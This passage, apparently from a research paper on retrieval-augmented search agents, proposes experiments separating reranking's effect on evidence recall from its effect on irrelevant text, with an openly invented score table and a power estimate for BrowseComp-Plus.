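A direct test of reranking would change the evidence and the irrelevant text separately. Experimenters could take the queries from an agent's finished runs and record the top five results for each query before and after reranking. They could then build four contexts for every question by combining either set of evidence documents with either set of irrelevant ones. The agent would answer from each context without searching. The scores here are invented, in percent:

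| | Irrelevant text before reranking | Irrelevant text after reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before reranking | 40 | 43 |
| Evidence after reranking | 50 | 54 |

In this example, reranking gains 14 points. Better retrieval accounts for 10 or 11 of them, through the extra evidence, and better use of the evidence accounts for the other 3 or 4, through the change in irrelevant text. All four contexts would need the same length and similar positions for the evidence, with neutral text filling any gaps. Substituting facts, as Tan and colleagues do, would keep answers from memory out of the comparison.

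Experiments with fixed queries can't measure how reranking affects later searches. To measure that, experimenters could pause a run just after a search and continue it from several copies. One copy would keep the original results. In another, a missing evidence document would replace neutral text, and in a third, the evidence would stay but the distractors would be replaced. Comparing the recall of later searches and the final answers would show whether distractors lead the model to search for the wrong things or to answer incorrectly from the evidence it has. Running several unchanged copies would show how much the results vary by chance.

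BrowseComp-Plus is large enough to detect only the larger of these effects. If two contexts led to different verdicts on 10% of its 830 questions, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy would be about 2.2 points either way. Running each context once could detect an effect as large as gpt-oss-20b's 3.1-point remainder at high effort, but detecting gpt-oss-120b's 0.9 points would require many more questions.
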